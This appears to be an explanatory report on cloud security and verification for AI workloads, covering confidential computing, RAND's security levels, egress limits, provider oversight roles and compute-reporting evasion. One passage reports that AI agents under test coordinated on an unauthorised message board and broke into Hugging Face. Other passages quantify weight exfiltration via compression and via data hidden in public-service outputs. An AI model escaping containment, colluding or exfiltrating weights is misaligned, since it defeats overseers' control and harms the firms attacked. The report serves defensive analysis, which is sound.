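# Cloud computing as a security and verification layer for AI workloads

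## Who must trust whom when AI runs in the cloud

In cloud computing, a provider rents out computers in its data centres, and customers use them over a network. Developers train most large AI models on such computers and serve them to the public the same way. Customers expect the provider to protect their models and data from thieves, other customers and, increasingly, the provider's own staff. Governments and researchers would also like the provider to help show what its chips are doing, especially whether somebody is training a very large model without telling the authorities.

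No party in this arrangement can check everything itself, so each has to trust another about something. Much of the technology and law in this field is meant to reduce how much must be taken on trust, or to shift that trust to a party with less reason to lie.

### One model, from training to serving

Suppose a developer wants to build a new language model but doesn't own enough chips. It rents a cluster of thousands of servers whose chips can work together on a single job. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which do simple arithmetic on huge arrays of numbers very fast.

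*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides the development and use of an AI model into four stages. During design, researchers try out model structures and datasets. During training, software runs a batch of examples through the model (a forward pass), measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how much each of the model's numbers contributed to that error (a backward pass), and adjusts the numbers slightly. It repeats this across a large dataset. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. During enhancement, the developer refines the weights on a smaller dataset. During deployment, the developer loads copies of the weights onto servers and lets people send in questions. Running a finished model on new input is usually called inference.

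Inference needs only a forward pass, while training also needs a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training on a passage of text takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as processing it. Training and inference also look different from outside. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A deployed model, by contrast, exchanges data with outside users all day.

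At every stage the developer's code, data and weights sit on machines that belong to someone else. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this as a three-way dilemma. The model's owner can't be sure that the provider's administrators won't copy the weights, and the provider can't be sure that the customer's software won't harm the host machine. The people whose data goes into the model, such as a hospital with patient records, have to worry about both the provider and the model's owner. An end user typing a private question into a chatbot has the same worries as the hospital.

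All of these parties also trust the chip maker. An NVIDIA GPU runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature, and a key fused into the chip establishes its identity (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). A customer can therefore confirm that the firmware is NVIDIA's, but has to trust NVIDIA that the firmware is good.

Auditors and governments are less directly involved. Auditors inspect the provider's controls on behalf of customers who can't visit the facilities themselves. Governments want reports, but customers also fear them. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

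### The layers of a cluster

Different parties control different layers of a cluster. In the table, the operator is whoever physically controls the servers, usually the cloud provider, and a tenant is a customer whose work runs on them.

| Layer | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Supplies power and cooling, keeps strangers out | Operator |
| Server | Holds processors, GPUs and memory, plus a small management processor through which technicians can reach the whole machine | Operator |
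| Hypervisor | Divides one server into separate virtual machines | Cloud provider; absent on "bare metal" |
| Guest software | Runs the tenant's operating system and AI code | Tenant |
| GPU | Does the arithmetic | Operator owns it, chip maker signs its firmware, tenant's software gives it work |
| Chip-to-chip links | Carry data between GPUs in one server | Operator installs them, tenant's job uses them |
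| Network | Joins servers to each other and to the internet | Cloud provider, even on bare metal |
| Storage | Keeps datasets and saved weights | Cloud provider runs it, tenant sets access and encryption |
| Scheduler | Assigns machines to jobs and tracks who uses what | Cloud provider |

The provider can reach furthest into a customer's work through the hypervisor. On an ordinary rented machine with a GPU, the hypervisor has full access to both the system's memory and the GPU's, according to the computing magazine ACM Queue. So a provider's promise not to read its customers' weights is a policy that nothing in the machine enforces.

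Some customers instead rent bare metal, a whole server without the provider's hypervisor. The customer is then responsible for all the software, while the provider keeps control of the network and can still meter each server's electricity. Large AI jobs tend to run on servers that only one customer uses anyway, so a frontier developer has less reason to worry about another customer on the same server than about the provider.

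Cloud providers and their customers divide responsibility for security. Providers guard the premises, patch firmware and run firewalls, while customers manage their own passwords, staff and data. Heim and colleagues judged that a careful customer using a careful provider is probably safe from most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers.

### Protecting a workload and establishing what it is

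Running AI in the cloud raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the workload is safe from everyone other than the customer, including the cloud provider. This matters to a customer whose model weights are worth stealing. The second is whether anyone other than the customer can establish what the workload is, which matters to a regulator with a rule about large training runs.

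Protecting a tenant's data from the cloud provider can make it harder to verify what the tenant is computing. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, which extends a trusted execution environment (an area of the hardware that even the server's administrator should not be able to read) from the main processor to the GPU. In its full form, this mode switches off the GPU's performance counters, which record activity such as the number of instructions executed. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a snoop could infer from the counters what the tenant's program is doing. The mode also limits the server's remote-management channel to anonymous readings about the card's health. But Heim and colleagues had listed performance counters among the ways a provider could measure how much computation a customer used, and switching them off removes that option for providers and regulators.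 NVIDIA also offers a development mode that leaves the counters on. According to ACM Queue, the chip's signed report on its own state (its attestation) shows when that mode is active, so a tenant who checks the report can tell if the provider has switched it on.

The loss of visibility is only partial, because chip-hours, network traffic and power at the server's plug can still be measured from outside. It might even reverse, since a chip that can sign a statement about the software it loaded could in principle help a customer prove to a regulator that, for example, a required safety test took place, without handing over the model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered proof at that level of detail impossible unless someone looked directly at the customer's code or data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists it as needing research and development, at least for AI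 accelerators and at the standard a regulator would want. Confidentiality is therefore becoming available before the means of proving such claims, which may never be developed.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider knows a lot about its customers without looking inside their workloads. It knows their names, billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses, as well as which chips each customer rented, how many and for how long. To keep the cluster healthy, it records power consumption and the traffic between servers. Some providers also collect more detailed readings, such as how busy each GPU's cores and memory are. Heim and colleagues based this account on published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. That is a small sample, but providers need much of this information to bill their customers.

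Some of these records are easier for a customer to falsify than others. Names and addresses are the easiest, since a determined customer can fake much of that information. Hours on a rented chip are very hard to fake. Power and network patterns fall in between, because a customer can distort them by running the job in an odd way, but doing so will likely slow the job down.

Cloud providers design their services so that they typically can't retain or inspect customers' code, training data and weights. Their terms also bar them from looking without permission unless the health of the cluster or a legal order requires it. But a hypervisor without confidential mode could still technically read the memory, and contracts, internal audits and the fear of losing customers are what keep the provider from doing so.

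### Four roles for the provider

Banks already check identities, keep records and report suspicious transfers on behalf of the state. Heim and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for large-scale computing providers, which would have four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data against theft and disruption. As record keepers, they would store high-level information about who used how much computing. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities (know-your-customer, or KYC, checks), whether a job is training or inference, and whether the computation used matches what the customer declared. As enforcers, they would slow, limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

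There are few large cloud providers and each serves several AI firms, so a regulator can observe many developers by dealing with a handful of companies. Of the measures a provider could take, Heim and colleagues rated record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible, because providers already do both. They rated sorting large jobs into training and inference as likely feasible. They found that a provider would have to look at code or data to shut down one model and leave the rest of the account alone, because it doesn't otherwise know which model is which.

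A 2025 surveillance dispute, which had little to do with frontier AI, shows that a cloud provider can check an allegation against its own records and act without opening the customer's content. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, a use Microsoft's terms forbid. Seven weeks later, Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had examined its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, and had not opened the customer's content. The records supported elements of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions. But the allegation came from journalists, and Smith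 acknowledged that their sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Storage volumes alone would probably not have revealed that the files were phone calls.

This approach may also have limited reach. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds it uncertain whether a provider could distinguish ordinary heavy users from a customer who misuses a finished model by running a great deal of inference, for instance to hunt for security holes in software. Heim and colleagues limit their proposal to risks from large-scale training and deployment, and concede that it becomes less effective if dangerous models come to need less computing.

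### Four adversaries

Whether a safeguard works depends on whom it has to stop. Four adversaries cover most of the cases.

The mildest threat is another tenant, who rents from the same provider and controls only the software in their own machines. They want to access another customer's memory, or to leave a shared GPU in a state that harms its next user. A dishonest insider works for the provider and has administrator rights and perhaps a key to the server room. The management processor in each server gives the insider access close to that of a keyboard and screen plugged into the machine. The provider itself is honest in this case, and may catch the insider through its access logs.

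A dishonest customer pays its bills but lies about its workload. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this customer controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. It may disguise training as inference, or split one large job among accounts or providers so that each part stays under a reporting threshold, which is called compute structuring.

The dishonest operator is a much worse threat, because it controls the whole machine and may be deceiving an outside verifier, such as a regulator or treaty inspector. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), this adversary controls the chips' workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states. The inspector has one tamper-proof power meter outside the chip, and must still assume that the operator's declared work really ran.

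A defence against one of these threats can be useless against another. A hypervisor keeps tenants apart but does not stop an insider who administers it. Readings collected by the provider can expose a lying customer, but they are of little use if the provider is lying. Rahman and Tajdari therefore apply their method to an operator only if hardware prevents the operator from switching off or faking the readings.

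Research on private inference often assumes an "honest-but-curious" provider, one that would like to read the customer's prompts but follows the agreed procedure faithfully. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) makes this assumption and excludes a fully malicious provider, on the grounds that a provider depends on its customers' trust and would lose it if caught tampering. This seems reasonable for a company serving its own customers. It's a poor assumption when the concern is a training run hidden from a regulator, because the customer may be complicit.

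### When the developer is its own provider

This scheme of roles assumes that the provider and the developer are different firms, but often they aren't. According to *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That concentration helps a regulator who wants to deal with few firms. But Google and Meta also develop frontier models, and Epoch AI presumes that their laboratories mostly use the parent company's chips. xAI owned most of its own computing capacity before SpaceX acquired it. OpenAI and Anthropic have been the main exceptions, renting the vast majority of theirs.

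A cloud provider may also compete with its customers. SpaceX now leases part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which puts one developer's work on machines that a competitor owns. This gives the customer a strong reason to want protection from the operator. But when provider and customer have a financial stake in each other, they may work together to deceive. Heim and colleagues, with Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic in mind, warn that both sides then profit from fast progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

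The two big renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also moving towards sites of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI made pledges on electricity and water for "the campuses we own and operate", as Shapero reported in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*. Anthropic has a programme called Anthropic Direct, for chips that it controls in data centres built to its specifications. The programme is meant to cut costs by relying less on capacity rented from Google, Amazon and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, which cites reporting by the Financial Times. One site, in Louisiana, should open in 2027 with about 245 megawatts of computing.

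For developers of this kind, Heim and colleagues instead propose protection for whistleblowers, licences for the operators of large clusters, rules like those that govern banks owned by industrial companies, and inspections by the regulator itself. They also insist that a firm should not escape the rules by labelling its consumption internal. Anthropic's plan complicates oversight because it involves separate contracts with site developers, chip lessors and power suppliers, each of which will hold part of the record that a cloud provider would have held whole. A regulator could probably get meter readings from one and chip counts from another, but it would have to ask Anthropic what the chips were running.

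## Keeping other tenants, administrators and intruders out

A customer that rents machines for a valuable model first decides how much hardware to share with other tenants. It then separates its network, encrypts its files, decides who holds the keys and sets terms for access by the provider's staff. A very careful customer also limits how much data can leave. Most of these protections are older than modern AI. They are designed to stop other tenants, dishonest insiders and outside hackers, and the hackers often get in by posing as a customer or an employee. The protections rarely catch a customer that lies about its own workload, and a dishonest operator can switch most of them off.

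### Sharing a server or a network

Containers are the lightest way to share a server. Each one packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a server use the same operating-system kernel, the core software that controls the machine. A flaw in the kernel or in the tools around it can therefore let one customer reach another. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and another customer would have to break through the hypervisor to get in. A bare-metal customer has the whole server, although the provider still has to clean it between customers.

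Even a customer alone on its server shares a network with others. Providers divide the network so that one customer's machines can't contact another's, and some enforce the division on separate hardware. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, runs its networking, storage and security functions on data processing units (DPUs), which are small computers inside the server that the customer's software does not control. CoreWeave's *The Bar CISOs Should Set for AI Infrastructure* claims that no configuration file can open this boundary and no misconfiguration can weaken it. That is probably too strong, because the provider's staff have to configure the DPU too and could make mistakes. CoreWeave's technical documentation also limits the claim to "supported" machines. The separation still helps, because a tenant who takes over the server's main processor doesn't control the DPU. Customers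 can also leave gaps, since CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes them responsible for the operating systems and firewalls on their virtual servers.

Containers have turned out to be a weak boundary between customers. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that lets a container use a GPU. A malicious container could take control of its server and reach the data of any other customer on it. NVIDIA released a fix, and Wiz advised providers not to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart. NVIDIA's recommended design for confidential workloads runs each group of containers inside its own small virtual machine, so the containers no longer share the server's kernel.

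Services that run customers' models have a harder problem, because a model file can contain code. In 2024 Wiz reported that it had broken into the shared systems of two such services, Hugging Face and Replicate, by uploading malicious models. At Hugging Face, weak settings in the shared cluster would have let an attacker reach other customers' models. At Replicate, an attacker could have read and altered other customers' requests in a shared queue. In both cases the container failed first, and the internal systems behind it then accepted whatever came from it. Both companies fixed the flaws after Wiz told them.

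### Encryption and the keys

Encryption at rest scrambles stored files, so a stolen disk is unreadable without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data moving over a network. If the provider holds the keys, both methods protect the customer from thieves and wiretappers much better than from the provider's own staff.

A customer can instead keep the keys in its own system. Typically, one key encrypts the files and a second, master key encrypts the first. The provider stores the files and the encrypted file key, while the master key never leaves the customer's key manager. When a job needs the data, the key manager checks the request, unlocks the file key and logs the request. The customer can refuse all further requests. If the provider's storage service decrypts the files, it briefly handles both the file key and the readable data, but it handles neither if decryption happens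 only inside the customer's own software.

Customer-held keys stop an insider who can reach the storage but not the running machine from reading the data. They also limit what a provider could hand over under a legal order for stored files. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt data to work on it, so the weights are readable in memory while the job runs, unless the hardware also encrypts data in use. Withdrawing the key does not recall copies already made. For a regulator worried about a dishonest customer, these keys hinder more than they help, because they block access to stored files that the provider might otherwise have been able to examine.

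Storage keys also don't protect data from an intruder who can pass as the customer. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the keys Microsoft uses to sign login tokens, which show who a user is. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group sign tokens for business and government accounts as well. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft's email service decrypted the messages because the forged tokens identified the group as the account owners.

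The US State Department noticed the intrusion in a type of log that Microsoft charged extra for at the time. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, reported in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and it could not establish how the group had obtained the one it used. Microsoft has since moved its signing keys to dedicated security hardware, automated their replacement, and made more logs available at no extra charge. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025.

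### Access by the provider's staff

Providers sometimes need access to a customer's machine, for example to find out why a job keeps crashing. They usually limit who may enter, require approval and log what staff do. CoreWeave, for instance, describes its staff access as role-based and as needed. These controls deter dishonest insiders and help an honest provider catch them afterwards. But the access still exists, and an administrator with enough privileges may be able to approve a request improperly or tamper with the log.

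On an ordinary cloud server, only the provider's policy stops its staff from logging in or reading the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has tried to remove that access altogether. Its Nitro System moves networking, storage and management off the server's main processor onto separate cards, and leaves a small hypervisor to divide up the processor and memory. According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory. Maintenance staff can use only a fixed set of commands, which require authorisation, are logged and never return customer data.

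In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). According to AWS, NCC found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would undermine the company's claims, including that staff have no way to log in and that no administrative command can reach customer content. This is useful evidence, but AWS paid for the review and chose the claims. An architecture review is also better evidence of how the system should work than of whether every server in service matches the design. NCC later examined similar claims about AWS's managed version of Kubernetes, the software that assigns containers to machines. AWS says its staff can't install software on that service outside a controlled release process, and that customers who turn on audit logs can see anything staff do through the cluster's main interface.

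Nitro protects well against a dishonest insider but much less against AWS itself, which designs the cards and writes the software on them. The company could presumably release a version that allows access, whether by its own choice or under a government order. The design therefore helps a customer who trusts AWS as a company but worries about its thousands of employees much more than it helps a treaty inspector who suspects that AWS is hiding something, for whom it has almost no value.

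CoreWeave has taken a different approach, which puts more of the decisions in the customer's hands. On 21 October 2026 CoreWeave announced a "Zero Trust AI Framework" with six parts, and described five of them as things it already does:

- Customers can encrypt stored data with keys from their own key manager, from dedicated security hardware or from another cloud.
- The customer decides when support staff may enter and for what purpose, and the access ends when the work does.
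- Attestation services let the customer check a machine's hardware evidence before releasing a secret to it.
- CoreWeave encrypts traffic on its backbone network.
- CoreWeave does not use customers' prompts, data, weights or outputs to train its own models.

The sixth part, protection of data in use, is still a plan. CoreWeave intends to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between GPUs, starting with selected bare-metal machines. These include NVIDIA's new HGX Rubin NVL8 system, which CoreWeave expects to offer in the last quarter of 2026. CoreWeave also intends to support OpenShell, NVIDIA's secure environment for running AI agents.

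Until that arrives, the framework leaves a running model's weights readable in memory, where customers most need protection. Chen Goldberg, who runs product and engineering at CoreWeave, said security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior", but the commitment not to train on customers' data is such a promise. The control over support staff is stronger, but CoreWeave presumably runs the system that enforces it, and a customer can't easily confirm that there is no other way in. The attestation service may also be new. In an undated description of its security, CoreWeave said it was still developing a system to verify the full stack, from firmware to running software.

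### RAND's five security levels

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on who might try to steal its model. The US research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which lists 38 ways to steal a model. The report defines five security levels (SLs), each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last, and suggests measures for each. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND offered them as a guide rather than a standard for certification.

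| Level | Whom it should stop | What a cloud provider can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary guarded data centres and standard security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | The same data centres, plus a managed store for encryption keys |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A separate network for sensitive data, and machines that no other organisation shares |
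| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A bespoke service with at least a separate room, confidential computing and hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Perhaps a purpose-built, isolated site, with help from national security agencies |

Up to SL2, a customer gets much of the physical security by using a large cloud provider. The customer is responsible for most of the rest, including training staff, installing updates and keeping model weights off laptops. RAND warned that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks at that level.

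At SL3, the developer's own researchers use the weights through a restricted interface or on an isolated network, and RAND suggested letting no more than 20 people make copies. It also recommended that no third-party service have access to the weights. A strict reading would exclude any cloud provider whose administrators can read a machine's memory, but RAND still allowed cloud storage at this level. Nitro or confidential computing would partly resolve this tension.

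At SL4, RAND no longer trusted software alone for the most critical protections. It wanted logs that hardware makes impossible to edit and four independent layers of defence, each able to hold even if the other three failed. It suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet these requirements. For SL5, it asked for eight layers and considered the level unachievable in 2024.

The experts agreed on the lower levels but much less on the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. There is little public evidence to settle this, because such attacks are rarely disclosed.

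The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists, is trying to turn the top security level, SL5, into something companies can build. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft aims to let a laboratory reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch to it within six months of deciding to. The lead time is long because nobody can replace buildings and chips at short notice. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, in buildings that follow US rules for rooms holding secret intelligence.

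A private company may not be able to do this alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether it can vet its staff well enough without the government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only the government has the authority and the counterintelligence services the job requires. It also argues that companies will spend too little on security, because each extra layer costs them more than the last while most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. This seems right about the incentive, and it applies to cloud providers as much as to developers. A provider will build SL4 or SL5 sites if somebody pays for them, but it isn't yet clear who would.

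### Limiting what leaves

Most of the measures so far are meant to keep an attacker away from the weights. An egress limit is designed for the case where somebody has already reached them, and caps how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they got in. This defence is unusually robust because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

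Copying out 1 terabyte of model weights (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives defenders much more time to notice.

That is still far looser than the limits RAND suggested. One of its options for SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights, as long as the total output per year stays below, for example, 1% of the weights' size. For SL4 it suggested a limit of about 5% a year across all connections, enforced in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more. For a 1-terabyte model, 5% a year is about 13 kilobits per second, at which rate a full copy would take 20 years.

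A thief doesn't need a full copy, though. RAND advised defenders to assume that attackers will take only 4 bits of each weight, since models still work well at that precision, and that stealing even a quarter of some models might be dangerous. It recommended treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. The table shows how the 1-terabyte example changes with compression, assuming that the original uses 16 bits per weight.

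| Size of the stolen copy | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of the original per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| 4 times smaller | 33 minutes | 23 days | 5 years |
| 16 times smaller | 8 minutes | 6 days | 15 months |
| 100 times smaller | 80 seconds | 22 hours | 10 weeks |

The lower rows come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026). Engineers normally need a compressed model to run fast, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold. After repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% before compression.

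Their evidence for larger models is weaker. A model of 7 billion weights dropped from 70.5% to 65.5% at about 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5% at half that size, although they gave it much less repair training. Their most extreme figures, 100-fold and more, rest on how closely a 70-billion-weight model's compressed weights matched the originals, and they did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. A defender could therefore sensibly plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold more as a warning of what might be possible.

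Extra exits reduce the margin in the same way. Ten connections capped at 1 megabit per second each would let the 1-terabyte model out in about nine days, so the cap has to cover all connections together. Customer accounts can also be exits. Brown and colleagues modelled an intruder who breaks into a public AI service and hides pieces of the weights in the answers it sends to accounts the intruder controls. The time needed is the size of the copy divided by the amount of data the intruder can hide each day. That daily amount grows with the number of accounts and how much data each one receives.

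They assumed a model of 3.6 terabytes, up to 200,000 such accounts, ten pages of text per account per day and hidden data in a tenth of the output. A full copy would then take about 6,000 days, and with a 0.1% chance of detection each day, the theft would almost certainly fail. With 32-fold compression, it would take about 190 days and succeed roughly four times in five. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed copy would take under four days. The calculation is crude because it keeps the daily chance of detection the same however busy the intruder is, and it uses the largest number of accounts they thought could go unnoticed. But it suggests that a service producing images or video needs to keep that traffic away from the servers that hold the weights.

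RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought a limit would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, and others thought it would be ineffective and do severe harm. Both could be right, but about different services. If each person receives ten pages of text a day, a limit that lets out 5% of the size of a 1-terabyte model each year would serve about 4,600 people. A service with 100 million such users sends out about 3 terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the model. A strict limit therefore suits a model that a company uses internally much better than one it offers to the public. A public service could run many copies of the model behind separate limits, but an intruder who got into several of them could take a different piece from each.

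Text compresses much better than weights do, so a provider that compresses every answer before it leaves can set a tighter limit on outgoing data without turning users away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests placing a less capable model between the public and the most capable one. The weaker model writes the full answers and consults the stronger one only through questions whose answers take a few bits. Brown and colleagues also tried to make the weights harder to steal, but training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. A hidden mark recording when and where a copy was stored worked better and survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The mark only helps trace a model after it has been stolen.

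In the SL5 draft, the limit is physical and surrounds a "weight enclave", a part of the isolated network that must fit inside one facility. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. They speculate that sites might exchange their training updates once a day by carrying disks between them. This would severely restrict a provider that wants to join distant data centres into one large cluster.

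An egress limit works well against an intruder or insider who sends weights over the network. It does not stop somebody from walking out with a drive, so RAND paired it with guards and a ban on personal devices. A dishonest operator can raise the limit. The limit also does not protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research methods and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of those methods.

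In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Both the isolation around OpenAI's test and Hugging Face's defences against outsiders failed. OpenAI acted to contain the agents and later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. A cap on traffic volume would probably not have prevented the attack, because breaking into another company's systems takes far less traffic than copying a model. Containing such agents requires control over where their traffic can go, which for the riskiest tests may mean allowing no outside connection.

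## Encrypting models and data while they are in use

Storage encryption stops protecting a model's weights once a job loads them into memory. Confidential computing provides most of the missing protection by keeping the customer's memory encrypted and decrypting data only inside the processor, where the provider's software can't reach it. Ordinary processors have offered this for years. AI chips added it later, and the products on sale still cover only a few GPUs at a time.

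### How a confidential virtual machine works

Providers mostly sell this protection as a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can't read. AMD's current version of the technology is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. In both, an engine between the processor and the memory chips encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, with a different key for each virtual machine. The keys stay inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory through the hypervisor gets nothing readable.

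Encryption alone isn't enough, because the hypervisor still manages the server's memory. Memory is divided into small blocks called pages, and the hypervisor maps each address the virtual machine uses to a physical page. A malicious hypervisor could restore an old copy of a page, or swap two pages, without being able to read them. The virtual machine might then accept an old password that its owner had already changed. AMD's original SEV had this weakness.

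SEV-SNP adds a table with an entry for every physical page, recording which virtual machine owns the page and the address where it belongs. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses a page or the hypervisor tries to write to one, and blocks any access that doesn't match. The virtual machine also has to accept each page before first using it. If the hypervisor later substitutes another page, the processor raises an error because the virtual machine hasn't accepted the new one.

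TDX gives the same job to the TDX module, a small piece of Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor can't enter. The hypervisor can add or remove a page only through the module, which keeps the record of which virtual machine owns each page. Whenever the virtual machine pauses, the module also saves and clears the processor's registers, which hold the values currently in use.

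The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can shut it down at any time. It can also monitor when the machine sends data and how much, and detect roughly which memory pages the machine accesses. With a chatbot, the size and timing of network packets might reveal how long an answer was, even though the text is encrypted.

The customer also has to trust AMD or Intel, whose chips and firmware have flaws. Google Cloud's *release notes* for its confidential machines list four vulnerabilities between October 2025 and August 2026, two of them in TDX firmware. Someone with physical access to the server can attack it in additional ways.

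### A prompt's path through a confidential GPU

Suppose a hospital's software sends a patient's record to a model running in a confidential virtual machine with a GPU. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes two Google software kits, one for each end of this connection. The hospital's software first checks the server's attestation and sets up an encrypted session with it. It then sends the encrypted prompt over the provider's network, and only the inference server inside the virtual machine can decrypt it.

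The inference server decrypts the prompt and turns it into tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The tokens then travel to the GPU over a connection inside the server that the provider could tap. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains how NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs protect them on the way. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared key. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies the data from there, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it.

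The GPU then computes on unencrypted data in its own memory. The hardware protects this data by blocking the rest of the server from reading the GPU's memory and registers. The GPU's memory chips also sit in the same package as its processor, which makes them harder to tap than the server's main memory.

The model produces its answer one token at a time. Each token is encrypted again before it returns to the virtual machine through the bounce buffer, and the inference server encrypts the answer for the hospital.

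### From one GPU to a whole rack

The largest models are too big for one GPU. Qwen 3.5, which NVIDIA used for its 2026 speed tests, has 397 billion weights, which take up about 397 gigabytes at one byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would nearly fill three H200s. GPUs that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast chip-to-chip connection, and anyone who could read that traffic would learn something about the model and the prompts.

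The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 boards support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, which is more than enough to serve Qwen 3.5.

The Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Verdict's *Nvidia launches Rubin platform with six new chips targeting advanced AI* describes confidential computing across all of them. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that such racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle by July 2026. Customers may not be able to rent them with confidential mode switched on, because the provider's hypervisor and management software must also support it.

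Google has taken a similar step with its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). In November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, which pairs TPUs with AMD processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings, then gives it direct access to the protected memory. This should make the bounce buffer unnecessary, which may be why Google claims a performance penalty close to zero. Nobody outside Google can test that claim yet. Google has not published key security details, and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* found no specifications, prices or shipping dates.

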